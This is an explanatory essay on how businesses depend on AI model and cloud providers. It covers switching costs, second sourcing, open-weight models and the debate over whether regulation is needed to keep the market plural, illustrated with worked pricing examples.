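# Dependence on AI and cloud providers, and whether customers' freedom to switch can keep the market plural

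## What businesses depend on when they buy AI services

A business depends on AI providers when it relies on other companies for the AI models it uses and the computers that run them. Few businesses train their own large models. Most pay a model provider, which develops a model and sells access to it, or a cloud provider, which rents out computing, storage and software and often offers other companies' models too. There are few providers of either kind, and each can change its prices, its terms and which customers it serves. Many buyers try to protect themselves by using several models or clouds. Opinions differ on whether customers' freedom to leave is enough to keep a range of independent suppliers in the market, or whether that freedom needs legal support.

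### The path of one request

Staff at a hypothetical insurer use an in-house application to summarise accident reports. The suppliers in this example are real. When a claims handler presses a button, the application passes the report to a harness, the code that gives a model instructions and controls which tools it can use. The harness adds the insurer's rules, fetches the policy from a database and determines whether the model may look up anything else.

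The insurer may write this code itself. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* did so for its product Moby, a harness for online shops that runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. But a model provider may also supply the harness. Amazon sells a service for building agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, around a harness made by OpenAI and tuned for its models (Amazon, 2026). An insurer that builds on this service gets a working agent sooner, but the agent is best suited to OpenAI's models.

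A model gateway may come next. This is software that sits between a company's applications and its model providers and sends each request to a chosen model. Gateways are attractive because whoever runs one can redirect traffic, but using one can also change which of the other suppliers' promises apply. *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026), a customer's post on a Microsoft forum, quotes Anthropic's documentation for one of its products. Anthropic's assurance there that it received no conversation data applied to customers using Amazon's or Google's cloud service, but not to those going through a gateway.

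The request then reaches the model. The model provider trained it and decides which versions exist. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and the company that does this may not be the one that trained the model.

AI models run on cloud services, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, defines in its *Summary of final decision* (2025) as shared computing resources that customers use on demand, without owning the underlying hardware and software. Model providers are themselves cloud customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public that the company had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and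 SpaceXAI. Anthropic must pay much of that money however little its customers use. It also plans its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Three companies hold most of the cloud market. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives figures from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, for worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each, SpaceX (which owns the model provider xAI) 3%, and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce 2% each. Total spending was $168 billion, 55% more than a year earlier. Over that year AWS lost three percentage points and Google gained three, while the combined share of the top three fell only from 62% to 61%. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure, of which AI is only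 a part, and the ranking includes Anthropic as a seller although it rents computers from all three leaders.

AI services ultimately depend on chips. When Microsoft's cloud hosts Claude, the model runs on Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to a customer statement in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's contracts for TPUs and Nvidia-style processors (GPUs) at about $800 billion. That is more than Kahn's upper total of $750 billion for clouds and leased chips together, presumably because they counted the items in the filing differently. The insurer has no contract with any chip maker and will seldom know whose chips produced its summary. This makes its alternatives harder to count, because several models may depend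 on the same cloud provider or chip supplier, as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*.

### Three ways to buy a model

The insurer can buy access directly from the model provider, buy the same model through a cloud provider's marketplace, or download a model and run it.

Buying directly from the model's developer is the simplest arrangement. One company trains the model, runs it, bills for it and provides support. The buyer gets new features as soon as they are released and doesn't need a cloud provider's permission to use them. But it still depends fully on the model provider and, less visibly, on whichever clouds that provider rents.

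The marketplaces are Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's model catalogue and Microsoft Foundry. They look alike from outside, but the company that sends the bill is often not the company that runs the model:

| Purchase | Who runs the model | Who sends the bill | Who processes the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, direct | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
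| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic and AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Google Cloud offers two versions of Claude, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself, and InfoQ (2026) quotes an engineer who finds them much easier to get approved in German companies for that reason. Tech Wire Asia (2026), citing Microsoft's documentation, reports that Anthropic sells and operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, even though the charge appears on a Microsoft invoice. A Claude customer who chose Foundry to deal only with Microsoft is therefore also dealing with Anthropic.

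When the cloud provider runs the model, the buyer depends less on the company that made it. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, a guide for developers, states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines. AWS alone handles the data and sets the limits on how many requests a customer may send. Anthropic notes that on platforms operated by a partner, the partner also sets the date on which an old model retires, which can differ from Anthropic's own.

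In exchange, the buyer has taken on a second gatekeeper, the cloud provider. According to AWS, new features reach Bedrock once AWS has built them in, while the version that Anthropic runs gets them the same day as direct customers. The developers' guide lists many features missing from Bedrock, including web search, code execution and batch processing. A customer that needs its requests to stay in a single AWS region pays 10% more. The buyer also still depends on the model provider, which makes the model and has to agree to the sale. Until April 2026, an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI required developers to use Microsoft's cloud for most OpenAI services. The day after Microsoft and OpenAI revised it, Amazon and OpenAI announced that OpenAI's models would come to AWS, as Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) reported. AWS customers had no say in the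 agreement or its revision.

The different routes also don't compete much on price. AWS charges the same for the Claude Platform as Anthropic does directly, and Amazon announced in July 2026 that its prices for the GPT-5.6 models matched OpenAI's. The advantage of buying through the marketplace is that the spending counts towards commitments the customer has already made to its cloud provider. A company that has promised to spend a certain sum with AWS over several years therefore has a reason to buy its models there too.

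The remaining purchase is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run on computers of their choice. This reduces dependence on the model provider more than any marketplace does. The developer cannot raise the price of a copy the insurer already holds, switch it off, or alter its answers. The insurer still depends on the developer for any future version, and it takes on the work of running and securing the model.

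A business also needs somewhere to run the model. Most businesses cannot afford to build and maintain the equipment for AI systems, according to TechTarget's *The business case for a multi-cloud AI strategy*, and the equipment might stand idle much of the time if they did. So they rent it, usually from the same cloud providers as before. A rented processor is easier to replace than a particular model, but the replacement may well come from the same chipmaker.

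### Lock-in and the second source

Vendor lock-in occurs when leaving a supplier would cost a customer so much that it stays. This switching cost is everything the customer spends or loses by moving, apart from the new supplier's price. Suppose the insurer pays $100,000 a month for its model, a rival would do the work for $90,000, and the move would take $240,000 of engineering, testing and retraining. At a saving of $10,000 a month, the move would take two years to pay for itself. If the insurer expects both models to be out of date by then, it stays, and its current supplier can charge more than the rival does. Switching costs therefore worsen a buyer's outside option, which is the best deal it could get elsewhere.

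How much work a switch takes depends on what the customer is moving. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes three steps for moving Claude from Anthropic's machines to Microsoft's, provided the model is available on both. The customer creates a new deployment, changes a name in its application and deletes the old deployment. Moving between AWS's two versions of Claude, Bedrock and the Claude Platform, can take more work. AWS explains that they differ in how a customer's software proves its identity, and that Bedrock has its own interfaces while the Claude Platform uses Anthropic's. Bedrock has since added an entry point that accepts requests in Anthropic's format, but that entry point does not serve Claude Fable 5.2, the newest model in the range. A customer that changes to another company's model, rather than moving the same one, also has to check the new model's answers.

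An organisation is multi-cloud if it uses two or more cloud providers, and multi-model if it uses models from two or more model providers. An insurer that buys Claude and GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock is multi-model but uses one cloud. If it buys only Claude, through both Bedrock and Google Cloud, it is multi-cloud but uses one model provider. Neither term implies that the organisation can move its work from one provider to another.

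Official counts of multi-cloud use do not settle the matter either, because the CMA records a firm whose subsidiaries use separate clouds, with no communication between them, in the same way as a firm whose clouds work closely together (*Appendix I Prevalence of multi cloud*). Customers in the CMA's *Appendix C Quantitative surveys* distinguished between siloed, mirrored, integrated and commodity-based set-ups. Of these terms, only "mirrored" suggests on its face that the same work could run on either cloud.

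A worried buyer wants a second source, which is an alternative supplier that it has tested and can move work to. Suppose an insurer summarises claims with Claude, writes software with OpenAI's Codex and transcribes telephone calls with a Google model. It has three suppliers but has tested only one for each task. If Anthropic doubled its price, the insurer would have no tested alternative for its claims work, because the prompts, database connections and accuracy checks for that task exist only for Claude. A competitor with just two suppliers would be better placed if it had tested its claims work on both.

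The same pattern is common advice in the cloud business. TechTarget describes a company that trains a model on Google's cloud, uses Microsoft's for recognising images or speech, and runs the finished model on Amazon's. Each cloud does a different job, so the company may get the best tool for each, but it depends on three suppliers and cannot quickly replace any of them. TechTarget also recommends using several clouds as a way out of lock-in, but that works only if the company duplicates the same work on more than one cloud.

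### What a sole provider controls

A provider that a customer cannot replace controls the price, the contract terms, who is served, and how the model behaves. Plural provision is a market in which customers can move real work between several independent suppliers. It has to limit a provider's control over all four, and that requires more than one remedy.

Price is the most familiar thing businesses depend on when they buy AI services. A rival can hold the price down only if it can do the task and switching to it would cost less than paying the increase. Buying the same model through another cloud does not help if that cloud charges the model provider's own rates.

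Contract terms cover what a customer may do with the model, how long the provider keeps data and when it may suspend an account. Marciniak calls this private governance because customers can hardly negotiate these rules, which come to work like public ones. Contracts often make leaving easy. Kahn found that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or end the contract with little or no notice, which seems to put the company's own commitments at some risk. Anthropic has therefore been offering lower rates to businesses that sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. A customer with such a deal can test a second provider and still be unable to afford to switch, because it would have to pay both. Limiting a provider's control therefore requires both a rival with different terms and a contract that lets the customer leave.

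AI suppliers can refuse customers who are willing to pay. AWS sets separate access criteria for each Claude model in Bedrock, and Anthropic requires verification for its Mythos models. Amazon offers two of OpenAI's cybersecurity services only to eligible customers. There may be good reasons for such limits, but a company that is refused access needs another supplier that makes its own decision, or a copy of an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. Customers can also lose access they already have, as happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026. Having two marketplaces that sell the same model offers little protection if the model's developer decides to refuse or end access.

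Buyers most easily overlook the provider's control over how the model behaves. One of those two cybersecurity services is GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on general sale, with its safeguards adjusted for defensive work. The provider can therefore make the same model accept a request from one customer and refuse it from another. It also decides when to retire a version. Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule, so a customer there may have to move to a newer model that summarises accident reports a little differently, even if the old one suited it. To limit this, the insurer needs either a copy it can freeze or a second model it has already tried on its own reports, with its own staff checking the results.

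## The case that customers who can leave keep providers in check

Cloud companies, several model providers and some economists hold that customers' freedom to leave already limits what a provider can do to them. A provider that raises its price or worsens its terms risks losing business to a rival, so it will hold back if it foresees the loss. On this view, regulators who step in only add cost and uncertainty. In June 2026 a spokesperson for AWS told European regulators that customers "have more choice, lower prices, and greater flexibility than ever before", according to ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*.

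The argument doesn't need customers to leave often, or even at all. It needs providers to believe that they could.

### How an alternative limits the price

Suppose a buyer values provider A's AI service at $100 a month. Provider B's service is slightly worse, so the buyer values it at $90, and B charges $50. Switching to B would cost $120 in engineering and testing, or $10 a month spread over a year. After paying B and covering the switching cost, the buyer would have a surplus of $30 a month, which is its outside option. To keep the buyer, A must offer at least the same surplus, so it can charge at most $70 a month.

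Now suppose the buyer has already tried B on its own work, built the connections and trained its staff, so leaving would cost nothing more. B now offers a surplus of 40, so the most A can charge falls to 60. Without B, A could charge up to 100.

| The buyer's alternative | Surplus from leaving | The most A can charge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| B, move not prepared | 30 | 70 |
| B, move prepared | 40 | 60 |

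A's price ceiling is B's price, plus the amount by which the buyer prefers A, plus the cost of moving. In the middle row, that is 50 + 10 + 10 = 70. If B gets cheaper or better, or moving gets easier, the ceiling drops by the same amount.

The buyer keeps paying A in all of these cases, so a count of switches would find none. Yet the prepared second source has cut the most A can charge by 10 a month, because a threat to leave can limit prices even if nobody carries it out. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics of switching costs, warn against inferring that firms don't constrain each other's prices just because few customers switch.

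The same calculation applies to contract terms. If A adds a clause that the buyer would pay 5 a month to avoid, its service is worth 95 to the buyer, and the most A can charge falls from 70 to 65. A can choose between a high price and harsh terms, but no combination of the two can push the buyer's surplus below 30.

Preparation costs money. A buyer that spent the whole 120 in advance would at best save the same amount over the year. It would gain if the preparation stayed useful for longer, or if a smaller trial were enough to convince A. Farrell and Klemperer note that some customers pay to use more than one supplier to make their suppliers compete harder. They also cite research on American federal agencies, which in the late 1970s used their purchasing to force mainframe makers to build systems compatible with rivals' machines.

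Buyers who have not prepared to switch may benefit too. A provider that charges everybody the same price cannot raise it for captive customers without also raising it for those who can leave. Farrell and Klemperer explain that such a firm often compromises, setting a price between what it would charge captive customers alone and what it would charge the others. The protection weakens if the provider negotiates with each customer separately, since it can then offer discounts only to those who might leave. Model providers publish list prices but also strike private deals with large buyers.

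Firms can also compete earlier, while the customer is still choosing. Those that expect to earn a lot from a customer later will offer it a good deal to sign up. Farrell and Klemperer therefore think that markets with switching costs "can be more competitive than they look", and that a high price for an existing customer doesn't prove that competition has failed. Overall, though, they think switching costs raise average prices more often than they lower them, and they favour public policy that makes products compatible.

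### Why a seller may invite a rival

The example took B's existence for granted. Two papers from the 1980s explain why a seller might create a B on purpose.

*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) considers a customer who must spend money before a new product is of any use. Suppose the product is worth 100 to the customer and setup costs 40. The seller promises a price of 50, which would leave the customer 10 better off. But once the customer has spent the 40, it would pay up to 100 rather than go without, so the seller has a strong incentive to break its promise. A customer who expects this doesn't buy, and the seller earns nothing.

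The seller can solve this problem by licensing a second manufacturer. Competition between the two will hold down the later price, so the customer no longer has to trust the seller and spends the 40. The original seller earns money from its own sales and from royalties. Farrell and Gallini show that when setup costs are large, a monopolist can raise its profits by committing itself to future competition in this way, even if that competition is delayed. When setup costs are small, the monopolist can typically do as well without the commitment.

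Quality raises a similar problem. *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard 1987) analyses a market in which a contract can fix a product's price but not its quality. A sole supplier can let quality slip after agreeing the price, and buyers who expect this will order less. If the supplier licenses a competitor, both have to keep quality up to win orders, so buyers can trust the quality and demand grows. The extra demand may make licensing worthwhile even if two producers have higher costs than one.

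Choi and Thum (1997), in *Market Structure and the Timing of Technology Adoption with Network Externalities*, read both papers as describing a monopolist that commits itself not to take the gains its early customers created. They apply the idea to customers who must decide whether to wait for a better technology. If a single firm will own that technology and charge for all its advantages, customers gain nothing by waiting, so they buy the older one, and the owner loses the sale because of its power to charge high prices. If the owner licenses the technology, it can win the market in more cases.

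Buyers of AI services face both problems. The insurer from the earlier example has to write prompts, connect databases and set up accuracy checks before it gets any benefit. Its contract can set a price per request, but it can hardly specify how accurately the model will read an accident report next spring.

Shepard based some features of the analysis on the semiconductor industry, which also has the best-known history of second sourcing. Halfhill (2009) recounts it in *How Intel Got Big*, drawing partly on a lecture by the business historian Richard Tedlow. Chip production was unreliable in the 1970s, and large customers, especially the military, often refused to depend on one factory. When IBM chose Intel's 8088 processor for its first personal computer in 1981, it told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers. IBM wanted a dependable supply and lower prices. The licensees included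 AMD, Fujitsu, Harris and, according to the newsletter The Chip Letter, Mitsubishi.

Intel disliked the arrangement, which left it with only 30% of the market for the 8088. It also licensed the next chip, the 286, and had 65% of that market. It stopped licensing with the 386, introduced in 1985. The 386 had cost more than $100 million to develop, twice as much as the 286, and Intel now had enough reliable factories of its own to meet demand. Other companies had also begun to make IBM-compatible computers, so Intel needed IBM less. Intel kept 100% of the market for the 386 and went from a loss of $173 million in 1986 to a profit of $248 million in 1987.

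This history only partly supports the theory. IBM, which had much to lose, did insist on a second source before committing to Intel's chips. But Intel granted the licences more because IBM was strong enough to demand them than because of its own foresight. Intel's commitment also covered only the chips it had agreed to license. The licensed alternative disappeared with the 386, when customers already had software written for Intel's designs and wanted a new chip that would run it.

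AMD's later history is more encouraging for believers in competition, because the company learned to design compatible processors itself. In 2009 it held about 20% of the market, roughly its share as a licensee, and by then Intel had been forced to adopt AMD's 64-bit extensions to Intel's own architecture. However, AMD's version of the 386 came six years after Intel's, and Halfhill estimates that AMD took about 15 years to match Intel in design. Few buyers of AI services could wait that long for a rival to recover.

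The closest equivalent to these licences in AI is the sale of one company's model through several clouds. If AWS runs Claude on its own machines, its role is somewhat like AMD's when it made Intel's chips under licence, and a customer who can also get Claude from Google has some protection against a failure at AWS. The customer has much less protection against Anthropic, which can withhold its next model from the clouds, as Intel withheld the 386 from AMD.

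### Open-weight models as an alternative that stays

A developer that publishes a model's weights makes a stronger commitment than Intel did, because it cannot take back the copies. Farrell and Klemperer mention opening a standard as one way a firm can guarantee that it will face competition later. An open-weight model also affects customers who never use it.

The buyer in the earlier example, who had not prepared to move to B, would pay A up to 70. Suppose this buyer could also use an open-weight model that it values at only 70, with 20 a month for the computers to run it and another 10 for the move. This model offers a surplus of 40, more than B does, so the most A can charge falls to 60. The open model is the weakest of the three and the buyer may never install it, but it lowers A's ceiling because it is cheap enough to be the best alternative.

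An open model is also a more dependable alternative than a rival provider, which could raise its price, refuse the customer or go out of business. Any cloud company with suitable machines can host an open model, so others could undercut a host that charged much more than the cost of computing.

How much this helps depends on the work. For a harder task, the buyer might value the same open model at only 30. After spending 20 on computers and 10 on moving, the buyer would gain nothing from switching, so the model would no longer limit A's price. Open models should therefore restrain the price of routine work, such as sorting letters or summarising standard forms, more than the price of work that only the best models can do.

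Much of the industry endorses the general argument. By August 3, more than 270 organisations, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia, had signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights create competition among clouds, chips and applications as well as among model developers, and that customers want assurance that they won't be tied to one provider. They ask governments not to restrict open models prematurely, but also to help, including by investing in shared datasets and giving start-ups better access to computing.

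The signatories have commercial reasons to agree. A cloud company earns money from renting out computers whichever model a customer runs, and Nvidia sells the chips. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, is not a signatory.

Some business customers think the threat is real. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, head of the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" for AI companies and said some open models were just as good. This is one executive's opinion, but providers' sales staff presumably hear it from others too.

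Open models restrain prices over the long run only if developers keep releasing good ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* that Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but did not release those of Muse Spark, which it launched in 2026. OpenAI, by contrast, added open-weight models to its closed ones. A buyer can keep an old copy of Llama, but it becomes a weaker alternative as closed models improve.

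Xu and colleagues also work out how a developer should respond when it might lose a customer. In their theoretical market, a developer sets a fee and decides how openly to share information and tools that help a business adapt the developer's model. The business learns from using the model, which makes the same model family cheaper to adapt later. A rival model then enters the market. Openness helps the business now, but it also makes the rival model easier to adopt.

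If the business learns little that is specific to the developer's model, keeping it as a customer isn't worthwhile for the developer, which shares everything, charges a high fee and lets the business leave. If the business learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but shares less, to make leaving harder. If the business learns more still, the developer cuts the fee so that the business uses the model heavily, gains experience with it and stays.

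This last result is roughly the strongest support for the market-pressure argument, because the threat of a future competitor lowers today's price. But the discount works by making the customer more attached to its supplier. In the middle case, the same threat leads the developer to make leaving harder instead of offering the customer a better deal.

### The case against more regulation

Amazon has used these ideas to oppose EU regulation. In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, AWS and Azure, should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). This law puts extra duties on large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. Both companies objected, according to The Next Web's *Brussels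 moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026).

In *Why applying the DMA to cloud would regulate away EU competitiveness*, Amazon cites a Deloitte figure that more than 70% of European customers use several cloud providers, and adds that 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to equipment on customers' own premises. It also points to falling prices and new investment by competitors, including an €11 billion data centre that STACKIT has announced in Germany. Since 2024, AWS has waived egress fees, its charges for moving data out, for customers who leave altogether.

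These facts are relevant, but they don't establish that a given customer could move. The 70% that use several clouds may not be able to move work between them. On-premises equipment is a real alternative for many older systems, but less so for large AI models. The fee waiver removes one part of the cost of leaving AWS entirely, but does less for a customer that wants to stay and keep a second cloud ready.

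Amazon also argues that the EU already has a suitable law. The Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch and to drop the charges for moving their data when they do. Amazon says more rules would duplicate or contradict it. This is a reasonable worry, but it means that in Europe Amazon is defending competition combined with a law that protects the right to leave, rather than competition alone.

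Amazon also denies that a cloud is the kind of gateway the DMA was meant to regulate. It rents computing and storage to businesses and has no say in which consumers they reach or what they charge. Many customers use the cloud only for internal work such as accounting. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, likewise objects to judging business services by criteria meant for consumer platforms.

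*Cloud Hidden, Rationale Unknown* (2026), a commentary from ITIF, another American think tank, argues that AWS and Azure must keep innovating or lose ground to Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. EU competition law typically presumes that a firm with less than 40% of a market is not dominant, and neither company has that much. ITIF also asks why the Commission has left out the German software company SAP, whose customers may be harder to win away.

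The question about SAP concerns fair treatment, and a good answer wouldn't make AWS easier to leave. The argument from market share is stronger, because a market with several large sellers gives new customers a choice. But A's ceiling doesn't depend on its market share. A provider with 20% of the market can still charge the full 100 to a customer for whom no other service works.

Finally, opponents warn that regulation has drawbacks. Amazon expects legal uncertainty to slow investment in European data centres and delay customers' access to new AI tools, though it gives no estimate. Xu and colleagues offer a more precise reason for caution, but they study compulsory openness rather than gatekeeper rules. If a law forces a developer to share everything, the developer may no longer be able to keep its customer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee to encourage the customer to stay. It immediately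 charges more, and the customer invests less in adapting the model. Society can lose more from this than it later gains from easier switching. This loss can disappear, however, if the customer can take its experience to the new model. A rule that made such experience portable might therefore avoid the harm that a rule about openness alone could cause.

### When the argument holds

The buyer needs a rival that can do its particular work, has capacity for it and will accept it as a customer. The rival must also be willing to compete. The example held B's price at 50, but if B follows A upwards and charges 60, the most A can charge the unprepared buyer rises from 70 to 80. This is a real danger when there are only a few providers. Farrell and Klemperer find that switching costs can lead firms to focus on their own customers instead of competing for their rivals' customers, which lets all of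 them charge more.

Moving also has to be affordable. If it cost 40 a month instead of 10, B would offer the buyer no surplus, and A could charge 100 as if B didn't exist. A provider can raise this cost with interfaces that work only with its own service or contracts that require a minimum spend. Farrell and Klemperer suggest that policymakers look closely when a powerful firm chooses such obstacles even though compatibility would cost it no more.

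Buyers also have to act early, because a customer has the most bargaining power before it has built anything, when every provider still wants its business. IBM asked for its second source when it chose the chip, before anyone had bought the computer. Contracts often fix only the current price, so a much worse offer can follow an attractive first one. A business that starts looking for another provider only after a price increase must pay the higher price until it has finished moving.

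## The case that only law can keep leaving possible

Competition authorities, campaigners and several academics doubt that most buyers can leave on such terms, and think only the law can keep leaving possible. They argue that suppliers profit from making it hard to leave, that buyers notice their dependence too late, and that rivals often can't grow large enough to offer a useful alternative.

Much of their evidence comes from cloud computing, an older market than that for AI models. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. AWS and Microsoft each take up to 40% of what British customers spend on cloud, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The regulator blamed barriers that "lock customers into their initial choice of provider", as quoted by Computer Weekly. Data Centre Review's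 *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025) reported that fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. Customers who rarely switch may still be able to threaten to leave, but Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had already warned in its *Cloud services market study final report* that some could not do so credibly, and that their number would probably grow as the market matured.

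The European Commission's preliminary case against AWS and Azure also rests partly on its view that both benefit from lock-in and high switching costs. Foo reports for Reuters that the Commission also considers their AI tools and partnerships decisive when customers choose a cloud. The Open Markets Institute campaigns against concentrated corporate power. In its *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* (2026), European director Max von Thun accuses Amazon and Microsoft of using their dominance to "lock in customers, lock out competitors, and extract rents". He wants the Commission to investigate Google's cloud too, because sparing it could give Google an unfair advantage.

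Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, sorts the obstacles to switching into technical ones such as closed interfaces, organisational ones such as services that don't work together across clouds, commercial ones such as bundling, and monetary ones such as egress fees and discounts for committed spending. Committed-spending discounts save customers money, but they can make it very expensive to use a rival for part of the work. Suppose a provider takes 10% off a customer's whole bill if the customer commits to buying services with a total list price of at least 90. A customer that needs services listed at 100 pays 90. If it moves a fifth of its work to a rival, it loses the discount and pays 80 for the rest. To keep the customer's total from rising, the rival would have to charge 10 or less for work that costs 18 at the discounted rate.

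### A low price first, a high price later

The economic theory behind these complaints starts with a result that favours the market. In a simple example, two identical sellers can each supply a service at a cost of 10 a year. A buyer needs the service for two years, and switching sellers after the first year would cost 6. Neither seller can commit in advance to a second-year price.

In that second year, the rival would lose money if it charged less than 10, and the buyer would also have to pay 6 to move, so the current seller can charge just under 16 and make a profit of 6. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for it by cutting their first-year price to 4, where the first-year loss equals the later gain. The buyer pays 4 and then 16, for a total of 20, the same as if moving had been free.

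| Cost of switching | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 14, if sellers can pay buyers to sign up | −4 | 24 | 20 |
| 14, if the first price can't go below zero | 0 | 24 | 24 |

This is the simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey and the basis of their warning against judging competition by the later price alone. It gives the market side a good reply to the regulators. Even if buyers don't foresee the increase, sellers do, and competition forces them to hand over the later profit in advance.

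The last row of the table shows one way the reply can fail. With a switching cost of 14, sellers would have to pay the buyer 4 to sign up. Few sellers will do this, because the offer would also attract people who take the money and never come back. If sellers stop at a price of zero, the buyer pays 4 too much over the two years.

Foresight begins to matter when the sellers differ. Suppose the switching cost is 6 again, but in the second year seller B's cost will be 7, while seller A's stays at 10. In that year A's customer would pay 13 (B's cost plus 6), and B's customer would pay 16 (A's cost plus 6). A would earn only 3 in the second year, so it can't offer a price below 7 in the first.

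A buyer who compares only opening prices will choose B at just under 7 and later pay 16, for a total of 23. A buyer who adds up both years knows that A would cost 20, so B has to cut its opening price to 4 to win the contract. The first buyer therefore pays 3 more for failing to foresee the dependence. Businesses trying out AI could easily make this mistake. The insurer that starts with a small trial on accident reports can hardly know how many prompts, database connections and staff habits it will have built around the model two years later.

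Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives broader reasons to expect the opening bargain to be too small. A seller that loses a customer today can usually win some of its rivals' customers later, so it doesn't compete for new customers quite as hard as the simple model assumes. Buyers who consider future prices respond less to a discount now. Sellers may spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, which leaves buyers worse off without making sellers richer. Most theoretical models therefore find that switching costs raise profits. Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence from real markets, though a few laboratory experiments support this finding.

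Even if the total price is fair, the pattern of prices can cause waste. In Klemperer's example, the printer is cheap and the ink is expensive, so people buy a better printer than they need and then print too little.

### Why a better rival may stay out

The two-period model assumes a second seller is ready from the start. But a company that arrives later, when most customers already have a supplier, must offer each of them a discount that covers the cost of switching. If the established firm is willing to cut its price to 10, a newcomer must charge 4 or less to win a customer whose switching cost is 6.

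Some of this difficulty is justified, since it makes little sense to spend 6 on a move that saves 2. But Farrell and Klemperer show that the difficulty can also keep out rivals whose entry would be worthwhile. Suppose an established firm charges 50 customers 10 each, which is what it costs to supply them, and another 50 customers are about to buy for the first time. A newcomer can supply the service at a cost of 6 per customer but needs all 100 customers to survive. Moving would cost the existing customers between 2 and 6 each, with an average of 4. If the newcomer has to charge everybody the same price, it must charge 4 to attract the customer with the highest moving cost. It would lose 2 on every sale, so it stays out, even though its entry would have saved 400 in production costs and caused only 200 in moving costs.

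Low opening prices can also keep newcomers out of the part of the market where they would normally start. Farrell and Klemperer mention the British drug company Napp, which charged hospitals less than a tenth of what it charged in the follow-on market outside hospitals. In 2001 the Office of Fair Trading found that new suppliers had great difficulty entering the hospital market, and it capped the follow-on price at five times the hospital price.

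The argument is weaker in a fast-growing market, because a newcomer can concentrate on customers who have no supplier yet. If an established firm must charge old and new customers the same price, it may keep that price high to profit from the old ones, which helps the newcomer. The cloud market is still growing fast, and lock-in will probably do more to keep rivals out once that growth slows. Manganelli points out that even now, a newcomer has a harder time if it needs enormous data centres before it can compete.

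### When the supplier also competes with its customers

A model provider may have another reason to treat a customer badly if the customer is also a competitor. Many providers sell applications as well as models, and some businesses that buy their models sell rival applications. Foreclosure is the use of control over an input, such as a model, to weaken rivals that need it. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out mathematically when foreclosure would be profitable.

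The theory assumes one model provider, which sells access to its AI model and also runs its own application. Several identical rivals run applications on the same model, and consumers choose among all the applications. The provider first sets the price of access and the quality of service, including speed, capacity and features, for itself and its rivals. The rivals then decide whether to take part. Finally, all the companies decide how much to invest in their applications and what to charge.

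Besanson models an application's quality as αq + (1 − α)e, a weighted average of the quality of the provider's service, q, and the application developer's own effort, e, where α is the weight of the provider's contribution. A rival with slow or limited access therefore has a worse product, however good its own work is. It also has less reason to improve that work, because fewer customers will pay for it.

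By giving its rivals worse service, the provider wins customers for its own application but loses access fees from rivals that close down or go elsewhere. It favours itself if

α · m · S · [(1 − S) + s] > p · r · η / q

On the left, m is the profit margin on the provider's application, S is that application's market share and s is the share of each rival. On the right, p is the price of access, r is the probability that a rival takes part, η is how strongly r responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality rivals receive. A provider thus has more reason to discriminate if its own application is very profitable and the AI model accounts for much of an application's quality, and less reason if access fees are high or rivals leave readily.

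In a simpler example, a rival application has 1,000 users. The provider earns $5 a month in access fees for each of them, and would earn $20 a month from each user of its own application. If the provider slowed the rival's service, 100 users would switch to the provider's application, for a gain of $1,500 a month after the lost fees. But if the rival moved to another model provider and took all its users with it, the provider would lose $5,000 a month. The slowdown is worth the risk only if the chance of such a move is below about 23%.

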